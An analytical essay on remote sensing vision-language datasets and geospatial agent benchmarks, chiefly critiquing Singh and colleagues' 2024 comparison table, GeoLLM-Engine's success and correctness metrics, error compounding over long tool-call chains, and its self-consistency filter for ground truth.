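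*Remote Sensing Vision-Language Foundation Models without Annotations via Ground Remote Alignment* (2023) describes GRAFT, which links satellite images to language through photographs taken on the ground at the same locations, so the satellite images need no text. *ChatEarthNet* (2024) is closer to the instruction datasets. It contains about 173,000 descriptions of Sentinel-2 images, which two versions of ChatGPT wrote using land-cover information. The paper suggests using the dataset for evaluation as well as training, but it contains descriptions rather than questions with checkable answers.

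A larger collection isn't necessarily more useful. Muhtar and colleagues repeated LHRS-Bot's training with RS5M, 1.5 million pairs from SkyScript, and their own 1.15 million pairs. Their own set gave the best results on nine of eleven tests, although RS5M was more than four times as large. Newer collections add other sensors but still consist mostly of ordinary colour images. *Exploring the Potential of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training for Multi-Source Remote Sensing Data* (2026) introduces one with 4.67 million images, about 93% of them RGB.

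### A conversation with three turns

Suppose a user gives GeoChat an aerial image of a harbour and asks whether there are any ships. The user then asks for the location of the large white ship at the top right, and finally for a description of it.

GeoChat's tests include items like each of these but score them separately. The first answer is right if it matches the reference "yes", and the second if its box overlaps the reference box enough. The third item supplies the correct box and compares the wording of the model's description with a reference, so mistakenly boxing a fishing boat in the second turn would not affect the third score. Kuckreja and colleagues call their tests a benchmark for conversations, but they report no score for a whole conversation.

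In actual use, the model receives the conversation so far, so earlier turns can affect later answers. Zhan and colleagues trained SkyEyeGPT on earlier turns for this reason. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, EarthGPT at first missed two planes at an airport, but it located all of them after it was asked how many there were and answered 15.

Scoring the whole conversation could show whether a model uses such context well. But the number of planes and the correct boxes stayed the same throughout. The image and the right answers in the harbour conversation also stay the same whatever the model replies, so questions about the ships can come in any order as long as it is clear which ship each one refers to. By contrast, a wrong date filter in the earlier vessel request changes which images the detector receives.

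### A language model that calls other models

In *Remote Sensing ChatGPT*, Guo, Su and colleagues (2024) built a system in which one step affects the next. The user supplies an image and a request. ChatGPT can't view the image, so a captioning model first describes it. ChatGPT then follows what is essentially the ReAct loop, choosing from seven tools that include an object detector, a land-use classifier and a counter.

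Counting the airplanes on a runway, for example, requires finding the runway, detecting the airplanes and counting those on the runway. If the first tool outlines a taxiway instead, the count may be wrong even if the other two tools work correctly. A chat model would have to give the number in a single step.

Guo and colleagues collected 138 requests from several users and labelled each with its one essential task, such as object detection for a request to locate a baseball diamond. A plan counted as correct if it included that task, regardless of any extra tool calls. The best version, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, got 131 of the 138 requests right (94.9%). One version of GPT-4 got 84.1% and another 63%. For object counting, even the best version chose correctly only 78.6% of the time.

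These figures measure the choice of tool, so a system that called the detector for the baseball diamond and then gave the user the wrong location would still have passed. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out the accuracy of the results, reasoning that anyone could replace the tools with better ones. That is reasonable for the detector, but it also leaves out the language model's own mistakes, such as calling tools in the wrong order or misreporting what they return. In one of their examples of failure, the system asked the land-use classifier for cultivated land, a category that the classifier didn't have. In another, the system made up an answer when its tools couldn't provide one.

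## The 2024 comparison of sixteen datasets as tests of agents

In April 2024, Singh and colleagues published a table comparing their own GeoLLM-Engine with sixteen other works, including Remote Sensing ChatGPT. They rated each entry on properties they thought a test of agents should have, and only GeoLLM-Engine had all of them.

Fourteen of the sixteen are the captioning, question-answering, object-location and chat datasets of 2017 to early 2024, along with the large training collections. The "Charting" row refers to *Charting New Territories* (Roberts, Lüddecke and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and five open models on street photographs, satellite images, maps and flags. The "RS-CLIP" row shares its name with a model introduced in *RS-CLIP* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023), but the row's numbers come from a different paper.

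The ratings and numbers below are as Singh and colleagues printed them, mistakes included. A dash means that they gave no number.

| Entry | Dynamic agent | Standalone interface | Diverse commands | Functional correctness | Images | Queries | Tasks per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charting | Yes | Yes | No | No | ~1,000 | – | 1 |
| GeoChat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ~150,000 | 318,000 | ~1† |
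| ChatEarthNet | No | No | Yes | No | 173,488 | 173,488 | ~1† |
| GRAFT | No | No | Yes | No | 18,9000,000 | – | 1 |
| RSVG | No | No | Yes | No | 17,402 | 38,320 | 1 |
| RSGPT | No | No | No | No | – | 2,585 | 1 |
| RemoteCLIP | No | No | Yes | No | – | – | 1 |
| RS-CLIP | No | No | No | No | 45,134 | 225,670 | 1 |
| RSICD | No | No | Yes | No | 10,921 | 24,333 | 1 |
| Remote Sensing ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | – | ~1† |
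| SkyEyeGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | 968,000 | ~1† |
| SkyScript | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2,600,000 | 1,300,000 | 1 |
| RS5M | No | No | Yes | No | >5,000,000 | – | 1 |
| EarthGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | >1,000,000 | ~1† |
| RSVQA | No | No | Yes | No | 1,066,316 | 10,659 | 1 |
| LHRS-Bot | No | No | Yes | No | 15,000 | 1,150,000 | ~1† |
| GeoLLM-Engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,149,612 | 521,868 | 5.23 |

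None of the sixteen datasets gets a yes for functional correctness, and all of them have about one task per query, compared with 5.23 for GeoLLM-Engine. Thirteen get a yes for diverse commands, six for the interface and five for dynamic agents. Singh and colleagues never define the table's columns, so readers have to work out what a rating refers to before they can check it.

### What the columns seem to mean

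The earlier request for ships in the Indo-Pacific during November 2021 comes from the same paper, so it should be a fair test of the definitions.

The only hint about what counts as a dynamic agent is a footnote that mentions "dynamic chatGPT-like prompting capabilities". A reasonable definition is a system that takes follow-up prompts and chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. If the vessel search finds nothing because the agent loaded the wrong archive, a dynamic agent can load another one. It can also handle a follow-up like "now only the fishing boats" without starting over. GeoChat can take the follow-up but cannot load an archive, and Singh and colleagues still gave it a yes. They apparently required only that a user can hold a conversation with the system.

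A standalone interface is a self-contained application or engine, such as a live map, in which an agent can carry out a benchmark's requests. The vessel request needs one because the agent has to zoom a map and filter a loaded archive. *Evaluating Tool-Augmented Agents in Remote Sensing Platforms* (Singh, Fore and Stamoulis, 2024), a paper about the team's previous benchmark, GeoLLM-QA, has an even clearer example. An analyst zooms in on a map, draws a region and types "Detect all objects here". An agent can't work out what "here" means without access to the current state of the map.

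Diverse commands are requests that vary in wording and purpose. Singh and colleagues criticize template prompts and want requests phrased as an analyst would phrase them. A diverse benchmark might include the vessel request, a loosely worded version of it ("where were the ships around Indonesia in late 2021?") and a request with another purpose, such as finding out which detector works best on radar images. Diversity here is a property of the test items, whereas the dynamic-agent column is about the system that responds to them.

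Functional correctness is the easiest to define, because Singh and colleagues contrast it with the "textual surface form" of an answer. It means whether the agent did what the user asked, judged by its actions and their result rather than the wording of its reply. For the vessel request, a checker would compare the map position, the loaded database and the date window with the correct ones. An agent that filtered for October and then wrote "Here are the vessels for November 2021" would fail, even if its reply matched the reference reply exactly.

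In the count of tasks per query, a task is more or less a tool call. Singh and colleagues write "multiple tasks (tools) per query" and describe the same half a million items as tasks in one place and as tool calls in another. By that count, the vessel request is a single query with about six tasks, one for each step from moving the map to plotting the ships.

### Several turns or several tasks

The dagger in the last column marks six works covered by a footnote about ChatGPT-like prompting. Singh and colleagues grant that these works allow some back-and-forth, but argue that users mostly ask for one separate task at a time. They call this "multi-step single-task" and contrast it with several tasks in one query.

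The vessel request becomes a conversation of this kind if the user asks the system to move the map to the Indo-Pacific, then to load a radar archive, then to keep only images from the region, and so on up to the plot. The six tool calls are the same, but the user has done the planning, and a system could get every turn right without working out what should come next. The user can also step in when something goes wrong, for instance by suggesting another archive when the filter returns no images. With the original request, the agent has to break the job into tasks, order them and detect the empty result without help. For the footnote, it doesn't matter whether the agent issues its calls all at once or one after another, as long as they serve a single request.

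The footnote describes GeoChat, SkyEyeGPT, EarthGPT and LHRS-Bot quite well. It doesn't fit ChatEarthNet, a collection of image descriptions with no conversations. Its phrase "about one task per query" is also wrong for Remote Sensing ChatGPT, which can use several tools for a single request, but it does describe how Guo and colleagues tested that system, since they scored only one essential task per request.

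The column also mixes units. GeoLLM-Engine's 5.23 is an average number of tool calls, but a question in RSVQA requires none, so the "1" in that row must count the question itself. Measured in tool calls, most of the column would be zero. GeoLLM-Engine's requests also vary around their average, and some, like "Can you zoom the map to Seattle, WA?", take one call.

### Training data counted as queries

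Many of the numbers in the image and query columns describe training data rather than benchmarks. GRAFT, RemoteCLIP, RS5M and SkyScript are collections for training image and text encoders, or models trained on such collections. The rows for chat models mostly give the size of the instruction dataset. In several cases the same paper also has a much smaller test, which the comparison leaves out.

| Entry | Queries in the comparison | What that number counts | What the researchers tested with |
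|---|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | 318,000 | Training and test instructions together | 12,000 instructions set aside for testing |
| RSGPT | 2,585 | Training captions | 936 questions and 100 captions |
| LHRS-Bot | 1,150,000 | Image-text pairs for training | 690 new questions, plus existing datasets |
| SkyEyeGPT | 968,000 | Training samples | Eight existing datasets |
| SkyScript | 1,300,000 | Distinct captions | 30,000 image-text pairs for search, plus classification sets |
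| Remote Sensing ChatGPT | – | – | 138 requests |

LHRS-Bot's query count is nearly 1,700 times the number of questions in LHRS-Bench, the test Muhtar and colleagues wrote for it. Sometimes only part of a test can be used. *GeoViS* (2025), which presents a method for locating objects, keeps only the items in GeoChat's data that are about a single object, leaving 66,330 for training and 1,890 for testing.

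"Query" is also a loose term for these items. *SkyScript* generated its captions from map tags, and one begins "power pole, surrounded by power minor line with cables of 3". That is a useful label for training, but an analyst probably wouldn't type it.

### Wrong numbers and a wrong paper

Some entries are wrong. The RSVQA row lists 1,066,316 images and 10,659 queries, but Lobry and colleagues report these two numbers the other way around. The row also leaves out their low-resolution version.

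*ChatEarthNet* has 163,488 images, not 173,488. The extra 10,000 are second descriptions of a random subset of the images, generated with a more expensive version of ChatGPT. The number of images for GRAFT has a misplaced zero or comma and should presumably be 18.9 million.

For the RS-CLIP row, Singh and colleagues cite *Large Language Models for Captioning and Retrieving Remote Sensing Images* (Silva, Magalhães and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model with a different name, RS-CapRet. RS-CapRet connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through small trained layers, and it can write captions and find images that match a text. The row's 45,134 images and 225,670 captions are the totals for the four caption datasets that Silva and colleagues combined to train it (UCM-Captions, Sydney-Captions, RSICD and NWPU-Captions).

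The real RS-CLIP is meant to classify scenes without human labels. According to Weng and colleagues, it uses a pretrained model to guess labels for unlabelled satellite images and then trains on those guesses, adding more in each round.

Silva and colleagues also list 165,745 images and 828,725 captions for RemoteCLIP, so Singh and colleagues could have filled in that empty row from a paper they already cited. RSICD's captions are counted inconsistently. Its own row includes only the 24,333 distinct sentences, while the RS-CLIP total includes all 54,605, including duplicates.

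GeoLLM-Engine's own row also seems to have an error. It lists 521,868 queries, but that is probably the number of tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100,000 prompts that contain over half a million tasks. Dividing 521,868 by 100,000 gives 5.22, almost exactly the stated number of tasks per query, whereas 521,868 queries would contain about 2.7 million tasks. The corrected figure of 100,000 queries is lower than that of several other entries, though Singh and colleagues argue that complexity matters more than size.

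### Ratings that are hard to explain

In the 2024 comparison, *Charting New Territories* gets a yes for "dynamic agent" and "standalone interface" and a no for "diverse commands", but the opposite ratings would be easier to defend.

Roberts and colleagues used GPT-4V through OpenAI's API, which then allowed 100 requests a day, and through the ordinary ChatGPT website. They didn't build an agent or an interface. The website is presumably the reason for the "yes" on interface, but it had no live map they could move or image archive they could filter.

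Most of their experiments used a fixed prompt for each task, but one came closer to an agent's loop. They asked GPT-4V for about 50 coordinates tracing a country's outline, plotted the outline on a map, and gave the picture back with a request for a better version. The model thus received the result of its previous output, although a person had to do the plotting. Later outlines were generally less accurate than earlier ones. If this experiment is the reason for the "yes" on "dynamic agent", the rating has weak support.

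The "no" for diverse commands is odder, given how much the requests vary. Roberts and colleagues asked models to name the country in a street photograph, work out the season from a satellite image, count sea lions on a rock, turn an aerial image into a table of land-cover types and read coordinates off a map. Each experiment repeats one prompt, which may explain the "no", but RSVG gets a "yes" even though every item in it asks for a box around a described object.

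On a sample of 144 satellite images, the open model LLaVA-1.5 classified scenes slightly better than GPT-4V (56% against 52%). The study also includes map tasks, and one result from them probably matters more for agents. Given a gridded map of Europe, GPT-4V put only one capital, Madrid, in the right cell. It placed every capital correctly when it got a short written description of the map instead, by recalling each city's latitude and longitude and converting them to grid cells. An agent built on GPT-4V might therefore have done better with the map's coordinates than with a screenshot.

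The "no" that RSGPT gets for diverse commands is also hard to justify. Singh and colleagues may have looked only at its 2,585 training captions, which all answer the same request, to describe the image. But RSICD also consists of captions and gets a "yes". Hu and colleagues also wrote a test with varied, open-ended questions, which are arguably more diverse than RSVQA's template questions.

There doesn't seem to be any reading of the diverse-commands column that makes all its ratings consistent:

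- The RS-CLIP row gets a no even though its data include all of RSICD, which gets a yes.
- GRAFT gets a yes, but its makers trained it without any text annotations.
- Size can't be the criterion, because the RS-CLIP row has nine times as many captions as RSICD.
- In the GeoLLM-QA paper, Singh and colleagues criticised the tests of SkyEyeGPT and Remote Sensing ChatGPT for relying on templates. Both get a yes in the later table.

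For Remote Sensing ChatGPT, at least, the yes seems right, since Guo and colleagues collected their requests from several users.

The dynamic-agent column also has questionable ratings. LHRS-Bot gets a no and GeoChat a yes, though both are chat models and both have the dagger for ChatGPT-like prompting. RSGPT gets a no, although Kuckreja and colleagues, who built a rival model, credit it with good conversation ability. SkyScript gets a yes for interface, but its paper describes no interface of its own. The rating may come from Google Earth Engine, the online platform its makers used to download images.

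### What holds up after the corrections

The sizes can't be compared, and the diverse-commands column is best ignored. The ratings for dynamic agents and interfaces depend on how strictly those terms are defined. If a dynamic agent has to choose actions and respond to their results, only Remote Sensing ChatGPT clearly keeps its "yes" rating. It also has the strongest case among the sixteen for being rated as having an interface, because it runs real tools on the image a user supplies, though it has no live map or archive. Stricter definitions would therefore make GeoLLM-Engine stand out more, and Singh and colleagues were, if anything, generous to the other chat models in these two ratings.

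The finding about functional correctness still holds, because none of the sixteen datasets checks whether a series of actions led to the right result. Guo and colleagues came closest by checking whether the system planned to use the essential tool, but didn't check the outcome.

The sixteen noes in this column are a weaker criticism than they might seem. Most of these works involve no actions, so a functional check could examine only the answer, and the existing tests often check that fairly. The test for RSVG compares the position of a box with the correct position, so wording can't make a wrong box count as correct. The complaint about surface form applies much better to caption scores, which depend on overlapping words.

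The finding about tasks per query also holds in a weaker form. The tests in these papers score about one task per item, and GeoLLM-Engine's requests usually need several tool calls. But the two figures, 5.23 and 1, count different things, so they don't show that GeoLLM-Engine's requests are five times as complex.

Singh and colleagues drew up the comparison in which their own platform, GeoLLM-Engine, came first, and they chose columns that match its features. A column for reference answers written by people would have favoured RSGPT and LHRS-Bot, because people wrote the questions and answers for both tests, while GPT-4 generated most of GeoLLM-Engine's. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias.

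They also left out GeoLLM-QA, although they cite it elsewhere in the paper. It has 1,000 tasks on a web platform with a live map, and an agent succeeds at a task only if the final state of the platform matches the reference, so it would have received a yes for functional correctness. GeoLLM-QA was an earlier EO benchmark than GeoLLM-Engine to check the state an agent leaves behind, and the same three people created both.

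### Works that were never meant to test agents

Singh and colleagues listed all sixteen as benchmarks and compared them on these properties, but most had other purposes, such as teaching models to caption images or to match images with text. Roberts and colleagues chose a broad overview over a systematic study. These works don't test agents, but that isn't much of a criticism of them.

The criticism is fairer for systems whose makers present them as assistants or agents, such as GeoChat and Remote Sensing ChatGPT.

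Singh and colleagues also complain more broadly about where the field was putting its effort. They argue that a program can produce image-caption pairs, and that teams had released many datasets within a few months. Building an environment with working tools and a live map is harder, but a test of agents depends on it. The corrected table supports their complaint, since none of the sixteen works offers such an environment.

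## GeoLLM-Engine and the limits of single-step prompts, 2024

Singh and colleagues built two versions of such an environment. The first, GeoLLM-QA, has 1,000 tasks. A 2024 workshop programme lists it under an earlier name, Geo-ToolQA, with 500 tasks. GeoLLM-QA's main example is the request "Detect all objects here", in which "here" can only be understood from the live map.

In Geo-ToolQA, the agent has to read the region off the map, find images of it and run a detector on them, whereas an earlier kind of test would have supplied a cropped image of the region.

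### Geo-ToolQA

The benchmark has 117 tools and about 5,000 images from three detection datasets, including xView3-SAR. When the agent runs a detector, the benchmark returns the objects that people had labelled in the selected images, as if a perfect detector had found them. An agent that has to find all airplanes at Mexico City airport can therefore go wrong only by choosing the wrong images, detector or class. This keeps the agent's mistakes separate from the detector's, but it also means a language model that can't view images could get full marks.

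Singh and colleagues started with 25 template questions and had GPT-4 write variations. They wanted about one request in ten to rest on a false premise, such as a request to use a detector called NoNet to find Zeppelins around the mythical city of Atlantis. GPT-4 then generated the reference solutions, and people checked them.

With its two better prompting methods, GPT-4 Turbo got about 95% of its tool calls right but left the platform in the correct final state in only 33% to 35% of tasks. Singh and colleagues also scored the written replies by word overlap and found the scores unhelpful. "There are five airplanes" and "This image contains 5 planes" mean the same thing but share no words, so ROUGE-L would be zero.

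### State, actions and tools

GeoLLM-Engine, which Singh and colleagues presented at a computer-vision workshop in June 2024, is larger and needs much less human checking. It consists of a state, a set of actions and a set of tools. The state includes the map view, the loaded data, the date window and any open web pages. An action changes the state, usually through a tool call such as `filter_date` with start and end dates.

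GeoLLM-Engine has about 175 tools (the paper's inventory adds up to 174). The largest groups are for the map (31 tools), data analysis (28) and handling geographic data (23). Others run vision models, search the web or look things up in documents.

The tools work on 1,149,612 satellite images from seven public collections, and two collections for classifying land use and land cover supply 93% of them. The total seems to count some radar images twice, because it adds up only if SARFish, a dataset that extends xView3, contributes the same 23,432 images as xView3.

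Singh and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic, so the same calls from the same starting state always lead to the same final state. This lets a program replay a reference solution and an agent's solution and compare the results. The assumption is reasonable for a map and a fixed archive, but seems less safe for the tools that search Google or Bing, since search results change.

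Each task has four parts. For the earlier vessel request, they would be roughly these:

- The question *q* is the request itself.
- The tool sequence *T* is the series of calls from moving the map to plotting the ships.
- The reply *r* is what the agent writes to the user.
- The final state *S* is a map of the Indo-Pacific with the right archive loaded, the right dates selected and the ships plotted.

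Vessel requests belong to the most common kind of task on the platform, in which the agent loads data, filters it and plots the result. Other tasks involve navigating the interface, such as opening a search result or zooming to Seattle. In a third group, the agent looks up information, such as which detector works best for ships in radar images.

### Ground truth from ten attempts

Writing reference solutions for 100,000 requests by hand would take far too long, so Singh and colleagues automated most of the process:

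1. Team members wrote detailed requests, GPT-4 Turbo proposed solutions, and the team confirmed those that worked. They ended up with 250 requests that covered every tool and needed seven to eight tool interactions on average.
2. A program extracted the tool calls from these solutions and turned them into templates.
3. GPT-4 received all the templates, the 250 requests, and the categories, coordinates and dates of 1,000 randomly chosen database entries. It then generated new requests with solutions.
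4. For each new request, GPT-4 proposed ten solutions, and the engine ran them all.
5. If nine of the ten solutions reached the same final state, the request went into the benchmark with that state as its ground truth.

Only the first step required people. The last step relies on self-consistency, the idea that an answer is probably right if the model keeps reaching it.

### Success and correctness

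One of GeoLLM-Engine's two main scores is the success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent's result matches the reference. The benchmark compares the map view, the state of the interface, outputs such as detected objects, and the written reply. An agent can take unnecessary or mistaken steps and still succeed.

The correctness rate is about the tool calls themselves. A program compares them with the reference calls and counts four types of error: calling a tool that doesn't exist, calling one the task doesn't need, leaving out a needed one, and passing wrong arguments. If there are *E* errors and the reference solution uses *N* tools, then

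correctness = max(0, 1 − *E*/*N*).

The maximum keeps the score from going below zero when there are more errors than tools.

Suppose a user wants a map of the fishing vessels that xView3 records around the French island of Belle-Île. The reference solution has four calls: `db_load` to load xView3, `filter_coords` to select the area around the island, `filter_class` to keep only fishing vessels, and `scatter_plot` to draw the map.

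| What the agent does | Errors | Correctness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the four calls | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Makes the four calls and also looks up a description of a ship detector | 1 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Makes the four calls but filters for the wrong island | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Leaves out the class filter, so every kind of vessel appears | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Filters by land-cover class instead of vessel class | 2 | 0.5 | No |

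The unnecessary lookup wastes a little time and doesn't change the map, but it lowers correctness to 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, the same as searching around the wrong island. Using the wrong filter lowers correctness by twice as much because it counts as both an unneeded tool and a missing one.

Correctness is a poor guide to whether the user got the right map. Success measures that better, but it is less useful than correctness to a developer trying to find out what went wrong. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026) find in *Trust Before Autonomy* that the two scores often diverge in later benchmarks too.

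Neither score quite matches its description. Singh and colleagues write that correctness captures whether the agent calls the right functions in the expected order, but none of the checks they list tests the order. They also criticise other benchmarks for scoring the surface form of text, yet their own success check requires the reply to pass a ROUGE threshold. An agent that produces a correct map could therefore fail because its reply is unusually worded, which is the problem they pointed out in Geo-ToolQA.

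### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo scored

Singh and colleagues tested two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, each with three ways of prompting. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has the model reason step by step. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Chameleon breaks the request into parts and mostly handles one tool at a time. They ran each method with and without worked examples in the prompt, on 10,000 requests. These are seven of the twelve results:

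| Model and prompting | Correctness | Success | Land-cover recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chameleon, no examples | 38.08% | 40.94% | 49.52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CoT, no examples | 40.20% | 64.66% | 93.28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ReAct, with examples | 68.42% | 73.47% | 97.45% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Chameleon, with examples | 67.78% | 59.01% | 67.92% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CoT, no examples | 80.88% | 77.35% | 96.56% |
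| GPT-4 Turbo, ReAct, no examples | 84.27% | 80.03% | 98.83% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ReAct, with examples | 84.31% | 81.11% | 99.63% |

The best agent, GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct and examples, succeeded at 81.11% of tasks. For GPT-4 Turbo, more than half of the errors that lower correctness were missing tool calls. According to Angelidis and colleagues' reading of the error charts, 21% to 25% were wrong arguments and 14% to 21% were unneeded calls, the type most likely to be harmless.

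Success rates fell from above 95% for tasks that needed one tool call to below 70% for tasks that needed more than eight, and to below 27% for some agents. Angelidis and colleagues read the plotted values as 100% at one call. At ten calls, the values range from about 32% for CoT without examples to about 70% for ReAct without examples.

When Singh and colleagues increased the number of requests from 10,000 to 100,000, the success rate of GPT-4 Turbo with chain-of-thought prompting fell only slightly, from 77.35% to 76.81%. They conclude that researchers should make tasks more complex instead of adding more of the same kind.

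The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment adds little to it. If the same process generates all the requests, a larger sample should give about the same average, only more precisely. With 10,000 independent requests, the standard error is already about 0.4 percentage points, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance.

Later agents have done better in this environment. Angelidis and colleagues list results on a different set of 2,000 requests, where a single agent using GPT-4o succeeded 82.6% of the time. The best system, GeoLLM-Squad with OpenAI's o1, succeeded 97.2% of the time, with a correctness of 91.0%. Lee, Paramanayakam and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Geospatial Copilots for Remote Sensing Workflows*, designed GeoLLM-Squad to divide a request among specialised agents for areas such as maps, databases, farming and climate.

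Lee and colleagues also built a broader set of tasks with 521 functions. The single-agent version of GeoLLM-Engine, using the small model GPT-4o-mini, scored only 40% to 43% for correctness on these tasks. Lee and colleagues describe the original tasks as relying on fixed chains of loading, detecting and plotting, so a high score on those may not carry over to other work.

### Why short tasks make agents look alike

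GPT-4 Turbo did equally well with CoT and with ReAct on one-call tasks, but on ten-call tasks one method succeeded more than twice as often as the other. A benchmark with only one-call tasks would not have shown this difference.

Scoring only the final classification would also have hidden much of the difference between models. With CoT and no examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's land-cover recall was within about three points of GPT-4 Turbo's, but its success rate was 13 points lower and its correctness was half as high.

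A simple model helps explain why small differences in per-step accuracy grow with task length. If an agent gets each of *n* steps right independently with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. On an eight-step task, a 10-point gap per step becomes a gap of about 39 points, because an agent with *p* = 0.95 succeeds with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, and one with *p* = 0.85 succeeds with probability 0.85⁸, or about 0.27.

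Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be before its success rate falls to *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the answer is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For *s* = 0.5, that is about 4 steps at *p* = 0.85, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. An improvement from 95% to 99% looks small on a single-step test, but it makes the longest feasible task about five times as long.

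GeoLLM-Engine's results don't support the formula, even though 0.66 and 0.27 are close to its reported "below 70%" and "below 27%". GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on essentially 100% of one-call tasks, and 1 to the tenth power is 1, so the formula would predict no decline.

Using the correctness rate for *p* doesn't work either. GPT-4 Turbo with CoT and no examples had 80.9% correctness on tasks averaging about five calls, which would give 34% success, but it actually succeeded on 77%. In Geo-ToolQA, the same model with the same prompting had 94.6% correctness and 35% success, which would fit the formula only if each task took 19 calls. Correctness isn't the same as the probability of getting a step right, partly because harmless extra calls lower it. But the formula's prediction is far too low for one benchmark and probably far too high for the other, so it's hard to see how any adjustment could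 fix both.

### Where independence fails

The formula can be too pessimistic because agents sometimes recover from mistakes, and some mistakes, like the unnecessary lookup in the Belle-Île example, don't need undoing.

It can also be too optimistic, because one mistake can cause others. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words with a number for each, and in every turn it looks up a word and adds its number to a running total. The higher the share of wrong totals the researchers put into the record of earlier turns, the more mistakes the model made later. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it.

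Tool-using agents show a similar pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs in which a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence if the previous call had. The analysis compared runs of the same model on the same task, so differences in task difficulty alone don't explain the increase.

The clearest test of whether subtasks succeed independently comes from ordinary business software. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) links up to 20 dependent subtasks in a chain and also tests each subtask alone. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks on average. If successes were independent, it would have passed about 0.949²⁰, or 35%, of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. Across 19 models, excluding chains that seemed impossible to pass, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was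 74.4%.

Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, their grading of a chain skips some of the intermediate checks, so passing the chain is easier than passing every step separately. Second, a model that handles the early steps of a chain tends to handle the rest, so failures cluster in a few chains. If the second reason holds, the average single-step success rate is a poor predictor of success on any particular chain, because it combines chains the model nearly always completes with chains it nearly always fails.

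Researchers disagree about which way the formula usually errs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of agent failures, argues that long runs go wrong more often than the formula predicts, because most agents can hardly detect and undo an early error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that experiments haven't confirmed. It says runs tend to either go well or fail completely.

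One-step tests still can't show how an agent will do on an eight-call task. One could calculate that from *p*, measured on single steps, if errors were independent, but they aren't. The agent has to be tested on eight-call tasks.

### What a single step leaves out

A test that supplies the image and asks for one answer leaves some abilities untested, the first of which is choosing the data. In the vessel request, the agent has to pick an archive and decide between radar and optical images, whereas a counting question comes with the image already chosen. Having to fetch information can also lower a model's score, even when the question is easy to understand. Angelidis and colleagues cite MapEval, a test that uses online maps but no satellite images. All 11 models did worse when they had to retrieve the relevant facts than when the prompt included them, by 16.5 points on average.

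The order of calls matters because many depend on earlier ones. The agent can't filter an archive before loading it, and if it plots the ships before filtering by date, the map will show ships from other months.

Agents can easily get a tool's arguments slightly wrong, for example by calling `filter_coords` at the right time but with a box that misses half the island. Sometimes there is no single right value. Singh and colleagues mention a request for all cars in Madrid, which some users might mean to include the suburbs and others might not. Their checker has an adjustable tolerance for such cases, and success rises as they relax it. In Earth-Bench, a later EO benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues also examine, no model got more than 31.4% of the parameters right, although the best one called 78.9% of the needed tools.

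An agent can recover from an error only if its environment signals that something went wrong. A model that miscounts ships in a picture gets no such signal, whereas an agent that filters xView3 for the Indo-Pacific gets an empty table, and its next step shows how it responds to the error. Prompting an agent to check itself more often doesn't necessarily help. Angelidis and colleagues report an experiment in the GeoLLM-Engine environment in which adding steps for reflecting on errors and on whether to stop reduced the correctness of Llama 3.3 70B from 41.3% to 4.4%.

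Finally, an agent has to stop at the right time. A question-answering model is finished once it has answered, but an agent can stop too early, before it has plotted the ships, or keep calling tools after the map is already right. When asked about the Zeppelins of Atlantis, it should presumably stop almost immediately and tell the user that the request makes no sense. An agent can also do the task correctly and report the result wrongly. In APIFlow-Bench, 77% of the failed 20-part runs (again leaving out the seemingly impossible chains) had changed the system correctly but submitted an answer that failed the check. Nearly all of these came from two of the simulated systems, so the figure may not be typical.

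Single-step tests could cover some of this separately. A multiple-choice question could test the choice of which archive to load, and a function-calling test could check one set of arguments. These tests would help diagnose a weak agent, but *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that accuracy on single function calls doesn't predict success on longer tasks in which each call changes what comes next.

### What the consensus filter removes

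GeoLLM-Engine keeps only tasks on which GPT-4 agrees with itself. Suppose that on each attempt, GPT-4 reaches the same final state with probability *p*, independently of the other attempts. The chance that at least nine of ten attempts agree is then

10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰.

This is 91% for *p* = 0.95, 38% for *p* = 0.8 and 5% for *p* = 0.6. The benchmark would therefore exclude most requests that are difficult or ambiguous for GPT-4, which are the ones where it would be most useful to know how agents behave.

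The 250 requests that the team checked needed seven to eight tool interactions on average, while the 10,000 generated ones needed about five. The filter may have removed many of the longer tasks, or GPT-4 may have written shorter ones.

GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct and examples succeeded on 33% of the tasks in Geo-ToolQA and 81% in GeoLLM-Engine, which was supposed to be the harder benchmark. Differences in the success checks and the false-premise requests could explain part of the gap. GeoLLM-Engine also admits only tasks that GPT-4 solves consistently, which should make it fairly easy for GPT-4.

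The filter probably also makes the decline with length look smaller than it is. Long requests have more places where attempts can diverge, so those that pass the filter are likely to be unusually straightforward.

### When all ten attempts are wrong

Several attempts by one model can agree and still be wrong. GPT-4 may give the same wrong coordinates for a small island ten times. The engine would then save the wrong map as the ground truth, and an agent that found the right island would fail.

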